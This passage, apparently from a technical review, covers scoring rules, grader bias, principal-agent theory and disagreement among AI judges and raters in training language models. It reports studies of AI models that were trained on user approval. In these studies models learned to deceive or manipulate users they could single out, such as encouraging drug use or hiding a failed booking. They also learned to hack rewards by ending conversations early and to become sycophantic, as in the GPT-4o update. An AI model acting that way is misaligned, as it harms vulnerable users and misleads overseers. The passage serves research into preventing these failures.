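Grader anonymity matters most when only a few graders are biased. Suppose an agent believes an event has a probability of 0.7. For a report r, 2% of graders add a bonus of 0.4r to the Brier score, and the rest apply the plain score. An agent that doesn't know which grader it has maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.704, which is almost truthful. An agent that can identify the biased graders does best by reporting 0.9 to them and 0.7 to everyone else, and a test with typical graders would not detect the exaggeration.

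Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this pattern by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Most users approved of sound advice, but some approved of encouragement to give in. The background information about those users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

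When only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and still gave the others appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues found that the background only had to distinguish these users from the others, not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

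The team tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the behavior but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In another, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the filter stopped the model from claiming that it had made the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

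All the users in these experiments were simulated, and nobody knows how many real users would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually safer in this respect, because a model normally has no information about the person who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. The exception is when raters hold the conversation themselves, because what they write reveals something about them.

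Developers often give deployed assistants information about the reader by adding a user profile or past conversations to the prompt. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects *inappropriate agreement*, which they define as going along with a claim that calls for correction or qualification. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for particular invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, which suggests that the models were adapting to the reader and not just reacting to a longer prompt. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the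 message.

The test shows that models with ordinary training already answer differently when given information about the reader. It involved no training, so it can't show that a reward for pleasing particular readers caused the tailoring.

### Paying for a stake in the decision

The person asking for a report may be able to subtract a bias that can't be cancelled with an opposite one. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier considers an expert who cares what people do with a forecast. For example, a company's strategy chief might ask a division head how likely a new product is to sell well, knowing that the division will gain influence if the project goes ahead.

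In the kidney-stone case, suppose a doctor operates if the reported probability of a stone is at least 0.8, and the expert reporting it is a surgeon who values an operation at 0.1 points. If the surgeon believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of −0.21. Reporting 0.8 lowers the expected score to −0.22 but leads to the operation, for a total of −0.12, so the surgeon does better by exaggerating. The same is true for every belief between about 0.48 and 0.8, because reporting 0.8 lowers the expected Brier score by the square of the belief's distance from 0.8, which is less than 0.1 over that range.

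Boutilier's solution is to pay the expert a proper score minus the expert's stake in whatever decision follows. If the doctor operates, the surgeon gains 0.1 from the operation and loses 0.1 in payment. This leaves only the Brier score, so the surgeon's best report is 0.7. Boutilier proves that only payments of this form make honesty optimal for every belief.

The deduction can wait until after the decision, so the expert doesn't need to know in advance how the decision-maker will use the forecast. But the decision-maker needs to know exactly how much the expert values each decision under each outcome. If the decision-maker knows each value only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This limit falls to δ if the decision-maker always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. Under the Brier score with δ = 0.01, the report stays within about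 0.14 of the expert's belief in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

Misreporting is harmful only if it changes the decision. Boutilier therefore suggests a scoring rule with extra curvature near the thresholds where the decision changes, especially where a wrong decision would do great harm. Elsewhere the rule can penalize misreporting less.

Human experts may also refuse to take part. An expert who expects a favorable decision without giving a forecast will stay silent unless the payment covers what they might lose by being honest, and that payment can be large if the stake is large. A developer training a model doesn't have this problem and needs only the deduction, which is br for a grader with a known bonus of br. But developers rarely have a formula for what raters like.

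Boutilier assumes that everyone eventually learns the outcome, whatever the decision. If the decision affects the outcome, even an expert with no stake in the outcome can have a reason to give bad advice. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that paying an expert a Brier score for predicting the result of a recommended action fails in the same way as training a model on the Brier score alone. The expert does best to recommend an action whose result is certain, even if that result is bad. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment can reliably reward good recommendations only if it works like a share in the decision-maker's success. Such a payment gives the expert a strict incentive to be honest about how good the result will be on average, but not about the probabilities of particular results.

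### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an added reward upsetting the balance among rewards is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also included changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was.

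OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

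According to the longer account, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is a shift from one-sided discipline to subversion. It also fits the bias formula, in which a grader that rewards only approval does more harm as accuracy's share of the weight shrinks. But OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor a test without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed.

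OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat such problems as a reason to block them.

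### Later evidence on approval rewards

A few months later, researchers at Meta published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but a different weight on hearts for each. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

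| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts but quadrupled the loss in helpfulness. Similarly, in the bias formula, the bonus grows in proportion to the bias, while the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the bias. The "bye" column shows reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

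Han and colleagues observed that the heart reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which makes it close to a grader that ignores accuracy. They also used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so the helpfulness and safety rewards could limit the heart reward's effect only as far as habits learned on one set of prompts carried over to another. For future work, they suggest a gate that counts hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

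How strongly people favor agreeable answers depends heavily on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences between AI answers and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

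AI judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. They didn't mention sycophancy in the prompt, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting users who are factually wrong. The team trained a small Llama model on each rubric and on a matching one that emphasized the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was small, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

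Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training turns a bias in the reward into a change in behavior. In theory, training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here β measures how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 1 point more than every correction, and β is 1. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time. If it had started at 1%, it would agree only about 3% of the time after training, so a model that already corrects the mistake almost every time has some protection.

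To see how often reward models favor agreeing with the user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others.

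Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Boutilier's. The developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. As with Boutilier's deduction, the developer must first measure the bias, which here requires automatically detecting agreement with false claims. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

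## Effort across several tasks, and graders who set their rules separately

A truthful report can still be useless. A model that hasn't looked at the patient's scan can honestly put the probability of a stone at 50%, and under any proper rule that is its best report. The agent in the earlier sections already had a belief and only had to decide what to report. In practice, a model can often improve its belief before reporting, by running a search or reasoning for longer. The graders' rules affect how it divides its effort between this and making the answer read well, and therefore how much it knows.

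### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks for an employer (the principal). One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers will neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

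In the model, the agent puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer pays α₁ per unit of measured performance on task 1 and α₂ on task 2, plus a fixed wage. Leaving risk aside, the agent maximizes

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the agent's own cost of effort. In the most important case, this cost depends only on total effort. Moving a unit of effort from task 2 to task 1 then changes the agent's pay by α₁ − α₂ and costs nothing. If α₁ is even slightly higher, all the effort goes to task 1, so the agent works on both tasks only if the two rates are equal. An employer who can't measure task 2 has to set α₂ to zero, and therefore has to set α₁ to zero as well if both tasks matter.

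The agent still does some work when the incentive rate is zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to a point. Up to that point, the agent doesn't mind how the time is divided among tasks and follows the employer's wishes.

Suppose a model's two tasks are checking a fact and sounding convincing, and the graders can measure only how convincing it sounds. The model willingly supplies 10 units of effort in total, and supplying a different total T lowers its payoff by (T − 10)²/2. The answer's value to the reader is the product of the efforts on the two tasks. With no reward for sounding convincing, the model can split its effort evenly, and the answer is worth 5 × 5 = 25. With a reward of α per unit, even one as small as 0.01, the model puts 10 + α units into sounding convincing and none into checking, so the answer's value falls to 0.

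Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best rate on the measured task is zero whenever the unmeasured task is essential in this way, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial construction contracts often include one, and commercial buyers find it easier to specify and check quality.

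The result is so extreme because each unit of effort on one task displaces a whole unit on the other. Suppose instead that each extra unit of effort on sounding convincing displaces k units of checking, and that a unit of either is worth 1 to the reader. That extra unit then has a net value of 1 − k, which is also the best rate of pay for a risk-neutral agent that does some checking unpaid. If k is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If the tasks support each other, k is negative and the best rate is above 1. This could happen if a model has to find a source to sound convincing and checks the fact along the way.

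### What carries over to a trained model

Tasks also compete for a model's effort wherever it has a limited number of searches or words. The cost of effort differs because the developer creates it through length penalties and limits. Risk aversion matters little, and a fixed wage has no equivalent in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward.

The assumption about willing work applies only partly to models. A model may check facts without being rewarded because earlier training made this a habit, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve it. But the model's division of effort depends on its earlier training as well as on the prompt, unlike that of a worker who is indifferent between tasks and can simply follow instructions.

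The ideal agent also abandons checking as soon as the other task pays more. A policy changes gradually, and only if the answers it writes differ in how much checking went into them. A small reward for sounding convincing may therefore take a long time to do harm. (A later section covers experiments in which easy rewards crowd out hard ones.)

An employer can restrict what the agent does instead of changing the rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that many offices ban personal phone calls, and that such limits make most sense where performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission has a reason to get back to work that a clerk on a fixed wage lacks. A developer who can't measure how much effort a model puts into checking its answers could require a fixed answer template, which would leave the model less room to put effort into persuasion.

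### Rewarding the effort of finding out

If the graders later learn the truth about every claim, they can score all the claims with proper rules. Which proper rule they choose still matters, because some give the agent a stronger reason to investigate than others. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the proper rule that gives the strongest reason.

In the model, a forecaster starts with a known prior belief and either makes an effort or doesn't. Effort produces a signal that may sharpen the belief. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise a designer could strengthen any incentive by scaling them up. The best scoring rule is the one under which effort raises the expected score the most.

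For a single yes-or-no fact with a prior of 50%, the best rule is the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the report is on the right side of 50%. If effort moves the belief to either 40% or 60%, the expected zero-one score rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while the expected Brier score, shifted to run from 0 to 1, rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. The zero-one score doesn't give the agent a reason to report 60% instead of 90%, but mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule does, and it barely weakens the incentive to investigate. For other priors, the threshold moves from 50% to the prior, so the designer has to know the prior. The Brier score doesn't require this knowledge, and Li and colleagues prove that its worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can achieve without it.

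The choice of rule matters more when the report covers many facts. Suppose there are ten facts, each with a prior of 50%, and effort has an independent 10% chance of revealing each one. The obvious approach is to average ten zero-one scores. An agent that makes no effort then expects 0.50. Effort reveals one fact on average and raises the expected score for that fact from 0.5 to 1, but each fact counts for only a tenth of the total, so the overall expected score rises only to 0.55.

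The alternative is to score only the fact on which the report differs most from the prior. Effort has a 65% chance of revealing at least one fact, in which case the agent scores 1. Otherwise the agent expects 0.5, so its expected score with effort is about 0.83. If effort is as bad for the agent as losing 0.1 points, it will investigate under this rule but not under the averaging rule.

| Number of facts (n), each revealed with probability 1/n | Gain from effort, average of all scores | Gain from effort, one fact scored |
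|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

Grading one fact at random is no better than averaging, because both give the same expected score. Li and colleagues make this point about spot checks, where an instructor grades one randomly chosen piece of work.

Scoring a single fact still rewards truthful reporting because the choice of which fact to score depends only on the report. In the earlier example, where taking the higher of two scores led the agent to exaggerate, the choice of score depended on the outcome. The rule here is equivalent to letting the agent name one fact and state a probability for it. The agent does best by naming the fact with the highest expected score and reporting its real belief. It has no reason to be careful about the other nine facts unless the designer again mixes in a strictly proper score for all ten.

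Li and colleagues prove that scoring one fact in this way is optimal when the possible beliefs after effort are spread symmetrically around the prior. In other cases, the best rule of this type provides at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, even if the facts are correlated. The disadvantage of averaging can grow in proportion to the number of facts.

The work grew out of a problem with grading students' reviews of each other's homework. The rule gives students the most credit for spotting rare mistakes. If 80% of proofs include a required step, a student who is sure that a proof lacks the step expects a score of 1 for reporting this, while a student who is sure that the step is there expects only 0.625.

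The main limitation is that effort is all or nothing. Suppose the agent can check the ten facts one at a time, and each check takes effort worth 0.02 points and settles the fact. If the score is the average over all ten facts, each check adds 0.05 points, so the agent checks all ten. If only one fact counts, the first check raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1 and the rest add nothing, so the agent stops after one. Li and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the agent can choose how much effort to put into each fact and has to get several facts right instead of one.

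### When graders choose their own rules

So far, one designer has set all the rules. But a benchmark maker might want calibrated answers while a product team wants users to come back. Economists call it *common agency* when several principals set terms for the same agent without coordinating.

Suppose a benchmark maker and a product team have equal weight, and each applies the Brier score plus a bonus of its own choosing, b₁r and b₂r. Away from the ends of the scale, the agent's best report is p + (b₁ + b₂)/4, where p is its belief, so each party's best bonus depends on the other's. The benchmark maker wants the report to equal p, so it sets b₁ = −b₂. The product team wants a report 0.1 higher, so it sets b₂ = 0.4 − b₁. These conditions can't both hold, so each party keeps changing its bonus in response to the other until one reaches a limit. If the benchmark maker can't go below −0.5, the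 product team settles on 0.9, and every report is 0.1 above the agent's belief.

A single designer has an easier task because of a standard result called the *revelation principle*. If the designer can achieve an outcome with some rule, it can achieve the same outcome with a rule that gives the agent no reason to misstate its private information. To build the second rule, the designer works out what the agent would report under the first rule for each possible belief, then asks for the belief and makes that report on the agent's behalf. For example, under a Brier score with a bonus of 0.4r for a report of r, an agent with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.9. The designer could instead ask for the belief, add 0.2 and apply the old rule to the result. The agent would then do best to state 0.7.

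The revelation principle doesn't generally hold with several principals. The agent's preferences about one principal's offer depend on what the others offer, so its belief is no longer the only private information that matters. Martimort and Stole (2001), in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games*, identify three ways in which the principle fails. The agent's choices may coordinate the principals' actions in ways that separate truthful reports can't reproduce. One principal may want the agent to lie to another. Options that the agent never uses may also matter, which they consider the most important problem in practice.

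An example with two principals, who each control one action (A, B or C), illustrates the last problem. Each cell shows the payoffs to principal 1, principal 2 and the agent.

| | Principal 2: A | Principal 2: B | Principal 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1: A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Principal 1: B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Principal 1: C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

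The agent has no private information here, so under the revelation principle each principal could pick a single action. If they do, both picking B is not stable, because principal 2 could switch to A and earn 2 instead of 1. Both picking C is stable, but everyone earns 0. If each principal instead lets the agent choose between B and C, the agent chooses B from both, and everyone earns 1. If principal 2 then switches to A, the agent will choose C from principal 1, earning 10 and leaving principal 2 with −1. Option C therefore deters the switch even though the agent never chooses it when both principals offer B and C. A designer who follows the proof of the revelation principle would remove this unused option, and the arrangement would no longer be stable.

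### Menus and extended reports

Martimort and Stole replace the revelation principle with a result now called the *menu theorem*, which Michael Peters also proved. Under the theorem, any equilibrium outcome of a game between principals, however complicated their rules, can also arise in an equilibrium where each principal just offers a menu and the agent chooses from it.

A scoring rule is already a menu in this sense. Under the Brier score, each report selects a bet with one score for yes and another for no. Reporting 0.7 selects the bet that gives −0.09 if the patient has a stone and −0.49 if not.

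The menu theorem doesn't identify which menus the principals will offer or what the agent will choose from them. In an earlier approach, Larry Epstein and Peters had the agent describe the other principals' rules to each principal. But those rules may depend on how the agent describes the first principal's rule, and so on. Epstein and Peters proved that a language that can express this endless chain exists, but it is too complex for most applications.

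Pavan and Calzolari (2010) propose a simpler extended report, in which the agent states its private information and which contracts it is choosing from the other principals. In the example above, principal 1 could promise B if the agent reports taking B from principal 2, and C if it reports taking A. The agent does best by reporting truthfully, and the outcome in which everyone earns 1 is stable again.

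These reports don't cover every equilibrium. An agent that is indifferent between two contracts might choose at random, or react to offers it has turned down. Pavan and Calzolari doubt that this matters much in applications, and show how to extend the reports further to cover such cases.

*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng 2026) gives a method for finding the menus. The analyst takes the other principals' menus as given and works out how much the agent can gain from each option one principal might offer. That principal then faces an ordinary single-designer problem. After solving this problem for every principal, the analyst checks that the agent can break ties in a way that suits them all. The method works best when each principal cares only about its own contract and the agent's private information. It can't find equilibria that depend on unused options (Feng's "strategic shields"), such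 as C in the example.

This theory fits AI graders when separate parties set the rules and can react to one another, as benchmark makers, product teams and users sometimes do. A grader may then need to know what the other graders reward as well as what the model believes. The theory doesn't fit when one developer sets all the weights, even across many reward models and checks. That developer is a single principal, so the revelation principle applies, and the graders together form one rule. Outsiders then affect training only through the developer, who decides how much a benchmark result or a user's rating counts.

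Even when the principals are separate, a trained model differs from the agent in the theory. The agent sends each principal a separate message, but a model can do this only if it can tell the graders apart. The agent also knows every rule the principals offer and responds to any change immediately, whereas a model learns about a new rule only from its prompt or from further training.

### Splitting the work between copies

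A developer who controls all the rewards can also divide the tasks among agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers and many small tasks should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hardest to the other. The formal result depends on the workers' dislike of risk, but part of the reasoning carries over to models. A worker with only measurable tasks has no unmeasured task to neglect, so the employer can safely pay for performance.

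A developer could likewise reward one copy of a model for clear writing and have another copy, without that reward, check the facts. But some tasks are hard to separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a production worker may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Similarly, a copy rewarded for convincing text could overstate what the checking copy found.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when a designer gains by giving copies of one model different reward functions and combining their outputs. In their setup, an output is a mix of characteristics, but the rewards can depend only on coarser features.

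One of their examples can describe two graders, one for accuracy and one for clarity. Suppose a unit of research raises the accuracy score by 1, a unit of explanation raises the clarity score by 1, and a unit of generic medical padding raises both by 0.6. The designer wants an answer that is half research and half explanation, which scores 0.5 on each measure. An answer that is all padding scores 0.6 on each, so no reward that increases with both scores can produce the answer the designer wants. If the reward is a weighted average of the scores, the model does only research when the weight on accuracy is above 0.6, only explanation when it is below 0.4, and only padding in between. But if the designer rewards one copy of the model for accuracy alone and another for clarity alone, the first does only research and the second only explanation, and averaging their outputs gives the desired mixture.

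A designer can also keep only what the outputs have in common. Suppose a model can't produce good content without one of two kinds of error. If different rewards lead two copies to make different errors, keeping the overlap removes both kinds. The overlap can also help when the model could produce a clean answer but the rewards are too coarse to elicit one. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that at least one of these three mechanisms is necessary for combining outputs to expand what a designer can obtain. If the model can produce any mixture, keeping the overlap never helps, but adding outputs together still can.

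The combined output can be right even if no copy is truthful. For example, two copies with equal and opposite bonuses would each give a slanted report, but the average would match their belief.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan illustrated the theory by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers. They wanted a balance of complexity theory and macroeconomics, but their prompts could name only the broader subjects of computer science theory and economics. Merging the lists from two prompts gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest list from any single prompt of this kind had 74% and 0%. When they named both narrower topics in one prompt, the shares were 52% and 51% (a paper could count towards both), so the model could produce a balanced list and the difficulty came from the coarse instructions.

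Keeping only the overlap between lists produced smaller gains. In one case it reduced the share of papers on an unwanted topic to 22%, compared with 39% for the closest single prompt. Most of the results also held for newer models, including GPT-5.4. But the experiments steered the models with prompts, so they don't show whether copies trained on different rewards would divide the work as neatly.

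## How often reward models, raters and automatic checks disagree

Random grading errors usually do less harm in training than lasting differences between graders. To find out which is more common, researchers have to distinguish three problems. Suppose two AI judges score a diagnosis of a kidney stone. Either judge might score the same answer differently on a second reading. The two might keep disagreeing however many times each reads it. Or they might agree and both be wrong, which researchers can't detect by comparing their scores.

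### The same judge twice

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each pick the better of two good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The median was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. But the figure was above 20% on 28% of questions and reached 56% on one. It could exceed 50% because judges could also call a tie.

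Some of these reversals may not be random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that always favors the first answer would also reverse its verdict when the order changed. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and setting it to zero cut the figure to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

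A larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found that model judges are fairly repeatable. It collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models at a temperature of zero and measured repeatability for 16 of them, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The average was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 on MT-Bench. But it favored one of the two answer positions about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both, and repeating its verdicts would not reveal this bias.

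A judge can also contradict itself across comparisons, preferring answer A to B and B to C, but C to A. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such cycles in 4.9% of four-answer sets on average, and in 6.7% for the worst judge. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets. A GRPO group of eight answers has 28 pairs, compared with six in a set of four, so cycles have many more chances to form.

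When the team tried four versions of the instructions on one judge, the more accurate versions produced more cycles. Cycles appeared in 2.3% of sets at 76.8% accuracy and in 6.7% at 85.7%. Ties may explain part of this, since a tie counts as a miss in the accuracy score but can't help complete a cycle. Even without randomness, a judge that compares accuracy, brevity and tone and picks whichever answer wins on two of the three can produce the same cycle every time.

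### Different judges, the same answer

In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured how much one judge's repeated scores vary and how much different judges' scores vary, on the same scale. GPT-4o Mini scored 200 answers per task ten times each, and its scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on what it was judging. When GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored 200 answers, the standard deviation across the three judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large. The paper describes this as a ratio of variances, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the variance between judges was roughly 5 to 17 times the variance within one.

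The judges disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. On *faithfulness*, which is whether the source text supports an answer, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score 90% of the time. It rejected answers unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. The judges also ranked the answers differently, so they differed by more than a constant gap in strictness, which would be harmless when scores are added. Their rank correlations averaged between 0.43 and 0.68, about as low as their agreement on the scores themselves.

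Unclear rubrics cause some of the disagreement. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether cited sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims. The models disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions (30%), though in 44% of those cases only one model dissented. Disagreements about relevance most often involved a source that was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, and the rubric was unclear about how to treat such sources. But in two disputed cases that Liu and colleagues examined in *Judging the Judges*, the rubric was explicit and the judges still differed over how heavily to penalize violations and incomplete explanations.

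*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that judges' scores were valid for comparing models but unreliable for single answers. Judges agreed least on individual answers from some of the highest-scoring models. Because training rewards individual answers, a judge that ranks models well may still reward answers inconsistently.

### Tastes for length, content and citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, estimated which features of an answer win votes. They used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from SciArena, a collection with votes from 102 researchers, and had four AI judges choose between the same answers. The table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on one feature grows by one standard deviation and the other features are held constant. Figures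 in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |

Skywork is the only one of the four judges trained specifically as a reward model. It does not favor longer answers, but it penalizes citations much more than the researchers do. A panel of Llama, Gemma and Qwen would push a policy towards longer answers, and adding a fourth similar judge would not correct this.

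These preferences depend on the material. On a smaller set of 169 pairs, human experts strongly favored longer answers, by 21 points, and penalized citations that didn't match the reference list by 10 points. None of the four AI judges significantly penalized the mismatches. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges, including the same Llama model that favored length by 10 points in Hou and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questions, and Norman and colleagues didn't hold other features constant. Hou and colleagues' estimates are also correlations, so the judges may favor some other feature that longer answers tend to have.

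Reward models may be less consistent in training than standard tests suggest. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best ones match the labels 94% of the time on RewardBench, a set of paired good and bad answers, and 84% on its successor. Two models that each match 94% of the labels can disagree on at most 12% of the pairs. But reward models also give different scores to equally good answers, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that their scores track human ratings less closely when the answers are of similar quality. The answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy, so many will be close in quality. GRPO then divides the differences in score by the group's spread, which turns small, arbitrary differences into full-sized training signals.

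### How much people disagree

Human raters also disagree with each other. Yagubyan cites earlier studies in which people agreed 81% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% in Chatbot Arena. They can disagree much more on matters of taste. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the same outputs from eight systems that generate emotional text. Their agreement was 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One rater's average score was 2.86 and another's was 4.35, and they also favored different systems, so the ratings didn't identify a winner.

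Comparing answers in pairs removes some of the differences in how people use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. When they compared pairs, each person's ranking correlated more closely with the group's (0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores).

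Some disagreement seems to come from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of answers and found that those who went back and forth at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. Whether people gave the same reason for their choice was only weakly related to agreement, and the link fell just short of statistical significance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters answered related questions more consistently than chance, but their consistency varied widely, and no distinct group of careless raters stood out that a developer could remove.

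*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with experts on 10,461 pairs of answers and reports large disagreement on individual pairs, which a ranking of only a few models can hide. Such comparisons are rare because many preference datasets include only one person's rating of each answer or only the combined score. A reward model trained on that data learns a single target that may not match any one rater's opinion.

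### Raters and judges against automatic checks

Automatic checks and people often agree when one answer is clearly better. *WebCraftBench* (2026) scores web applications with software tests. After other annotators reviewed and corrected the human votes, the votes and the test scores favored the same application in 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%). In most of the pairs where they disagreed, the two applications had similar test scores.

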